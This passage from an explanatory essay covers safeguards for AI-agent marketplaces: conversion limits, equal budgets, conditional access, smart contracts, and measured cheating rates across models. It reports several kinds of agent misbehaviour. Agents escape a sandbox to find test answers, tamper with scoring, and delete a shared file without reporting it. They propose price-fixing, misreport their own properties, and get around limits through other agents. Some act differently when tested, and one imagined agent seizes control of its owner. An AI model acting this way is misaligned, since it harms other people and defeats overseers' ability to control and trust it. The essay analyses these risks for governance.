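A limit set at the level of ordinary use prevents most of the loss without reducing trade. Lowering it to $100,000 would save another $150,000 per theft but cost $5.5 million a year, so it would be worthwhile only if such a theft happened at least about every ten days.

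Real demand for conversion varies, and it would rise most in a crisis. If prices among the agents started to fall, honest principals would also want their money out, and a limit on conversion would give them a reason to rush, much as an approaching trading halt can. Some would sell their tokens at a discount outside the official exchange. The limit also would not stop thieves from spending tokens on computing time or on goods for delivery.

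The limit on how quickly tokens can be converted into dollars slows theft, but it does not protect a firm whose own agent loses $2 million on bad trades. However slow the conversion, the loss may leave the firm unable to pay its staff. A cap on how many tokens a firm could hold would reduce this danger, but it would also rule out large, useful trades.

People could check conversions before they go through, as both papers suggest for at least some transactions. If each check took a minute, 10,000 requests an hour would need about 170 people working without a break. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate its human checkers.

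### Equal budgets

A separate currency also lets its designers decide how much each user starts with. Drawing on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests giving every user's agent the same budget, then auctioning shared resources such as computing power and data.

For example, Ann's and Ben's agents each have 100 tokens, and the marketplace is selling ten hours of fast computing and ten data licences. Both users want the computing more, so its price rises to 15 tokens an hour while licences sell for 5 each. Ann's agent buys six hours and two licences, and Ben's buys four hours and eight licences. Everything is sold, and the result passes what Dworkin called the envy test, because neither user would prefer the other's purchases, which each could have had for the same 100 tokens.

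Equal budgets would stop an agent with bad goals from outbidding everyone else just because its owner is rich. But a more capable agent may still bid more cleverly or get more out of an hour of computing, and people without agents would need some other way to take part. The scheme also requires tight control over converting money into tokens, since a rich user could otherwise buy a larger budget.

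### Access that depends on the agent

The boundary between the two economies need not be equally permeable to every agent. Donnat's *Governing AI Economic Agency* divides it into six gates: legal standing, finance, digital services, the physical world, scarce resources such as energy and computing power, and the labour market. Each gate can be open, closed or open only to agents with certain verified properties. These properties are eight kinds of autonomy, including how independently an agent plans, acts, learns and manages other agents.

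Donnat gives the example of a small firm whose agent plans its own share trades within size limits. Under pressure from competitors, the firm removes the limits and lets the agent trade derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another asset, though people still have to sign them. Later, a new law lets automated entities make binding commitments, and the clearing houses that process derivatives start accepting orders directly from agents. Each change looks reasonable by itself, but together they let the agent take on obligations faster than anyone can review them, with partners that may not know they are dealing with software. Delaware's draft bill for companies run by AI agents would be a legal change of this sort.

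To prevent such combinations, Donnat would place tighter limits on an agent as it gains autonomy. For example, an agent that can create or coordinate sub-agents could make ordinary payments but would need a human's approval to borrow or buy shares. Donnat imagines an extreme case in which an agent multiplies itself, borrows money and buys a majority of the company that owns it. The same rule would block the loan and the purchase.

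Under conditional access, an institution has to consider what is inside an agent. But the conditions mainly concern what the agent can do, which is easier to check than what it wants. For example, the company that hosts an agent can see whether it starts other agents and can stop it from doing so. Donnat acknowledges that agents may misreport their own properties and that there are no reliable tests yet for properties like "high planning autonomy". Agents can also get around such conditions. An agent that may not create sub-agents might hire other agents in the marketplace instead.

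### Who controls the rules?

Everything so far assumes that the rules stay in force. Many of the proposals would enforce them with smart contracts, programs that hold money and release it automatically when certain conditions are met. These programs run as written, even when the code contains a mistake. In June 2016, someone exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund built from smart contracts on the Ethereum network, and drained about 3.6 million ether. Most of Ethereum's users then agreed to change the ledger so that investors could get their money back. The rescue worked because people could overrule the code, so enforcing rules with code does not prevent people from changing them.

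Capable agents may look for such flaws themselves. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported that a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test environment in July 2026. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to the site. A sandbox economy would have to contain agents like these while letting them do business with the outside world.

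Smart contracts also can't assess the quality of complicated work, so Tomašev and colleagues propose having an AI judge decide whether the contract should pay. Anyone who can deceive the judge can get paid without breaking the contract's code. Tomašev and colleagues propose that independent bodies supply the judges and test them strictly.

Agents and their owners can also try to change the rules legally. A firm that expects to pay $1 million a year in fines has a reason to spend almost that much each year to get the rule weakened. The companion paper's model leaves out this option because its rules are fixed. *Distributional AGI Safety* considers it and warns that powerful people, or a group of agents, could take over the systems that enforce the rules and disable them or turn them against others. It recommends several independent overseers and limits on how much power and computing any group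 of agents can gather, though somebody could try to change these rules too.

A further objection is that people could lose influence over firms and governments even if every agent obeys every rule. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of this work, firms and governments will have less reason to respond to what people want, and people will have less to bargain with. Governments funded by oil are a partial comparison, because they can more easily ignore citizens whose taxes they don't need.

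This could happen without any agent deceiving anyone or breaking a contract, so fines would not prevent it. The outcome isn't inevitable, because people would still have votes and property, and might have AI advisers to help them use both. Equal budgets of tokens would also give people some purchasing power that does not depend on their work. But somebody would have to keep issuing the tokens, and recipients might have little leverage if the issuer stopped.

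### Agents that can read the rules

Some researchers take a middle position, in which institutions partly make up for untrustworthy goals but agents must still be able and willing to follow the institutions' rules. Gillian Hadfield and colleagues develop one version in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They ask what an agent should do if a retailer tells it to choose suppliers by price, quality and reliability, and a local politician then urges it to drop a supplier who opposed the politician's re-election. In another case, a supplier with a record of late deliveries offers to pay into the agent's own crypto wallet. Like an incomplete contract, the retailer's instructions cover neither situation.

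Hadfield and colleagues want agents to have normative competence, the ability to work out what a community punishes and adjust to it. They also propose institutions that agents could consult, such as a retailers' association that publishes a standard against giving in to political pressure. For unclear cases, the association could offer a service that asks a human jury or predicts what one would decide. Agents would help enforce the rules by refusing to deal with those who break them. This would reduce the need for central penalties, although competitors who jointly refuse to deal with someone may violate antitrust law.

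Competence is not enough, because an agent that predicts punishment well can also find violations that nobody will punish. Hadfield and colleagues therefore add normative compliance, or following the community's rules even when a violation would probably go unpunished. They propose measuring it by counting an agent's forbidden acts, whether or not anyone catches them. But compliance in this sense is a disposition of the agent, and the bolder claim was that market rules would make such dispositions unnecessary.

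In 2025, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a narrower version of the idea, called law-following AI. Developers would build agents that refuse to break the law even when their principals tell them to. The law could impose such duties on agents without giving them the rights of a legal person.

In many hard cases, an agent cannot simply look up what is legal because laws have gaps and conflicts, as Hadfield and colleagues argue. But some of the worst conduct is plainly illegal. Claude Opus 5 had already recognised that price-fixing could be illegal when it proposed price floors in Andon Labs' simulation, so a better understanding of the law would probably not have stopped it.

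### Some models cheat far more than others

Models differ greatly in how often they break rules. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. In one run, an agent assigned to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The table gives results for seven of the 20 models. The Claude and Grok figures come from InternetUA, and the Gemini 3.8 Flash figure comes from Faisal.

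| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

All the models faced the same 25 scenarios, so different rules cannot explain the gap. Google's three models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

Suppose agents in a marketplace do 100,000 jobs a day, and monitoring catches 90% of cheating. If they cheated as often as GPT-6.2 Astra did in the test, 80 cases a day would go undetected. At Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate, 6,280 would. Monitoring would have to catch 99.87% of cheating to bring that down to 80. Choosing better-behaved agents can therefore reduce undetected cheating as much as a very large improvement in monitoring.

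The test rates are not forecasts for real markets. Gray Swan's scenarios are not commercial negotiations, and in ContractSim, Claude Opus 5 broke far more hosting contracts than catering contracts even though the two games had the same structure. Agents may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. OpenAI mentions this limitation in its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, but still calls alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour and treats monitoring as a complement.

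Even the best result in the table is above zero, which is a reason to have several layers of defence. Four layers that each miss a tenth of all dangerous acts let through only one act in 10,000 if their failures are unrelated, but one in ten if they all share the same weakness. Tomašev and colleagues say that their framework depends on failures being largely uncorrelated. That would be hard to achieve if the agents, the monitor and the judge all ran on the same language model, since a message that caused one to fail might cause them all to fail. A marketplace could reduce the risk by using judges and monitors from different developers, and by enforcing spending limits with ordinary software, which persuasive messages can't influence.
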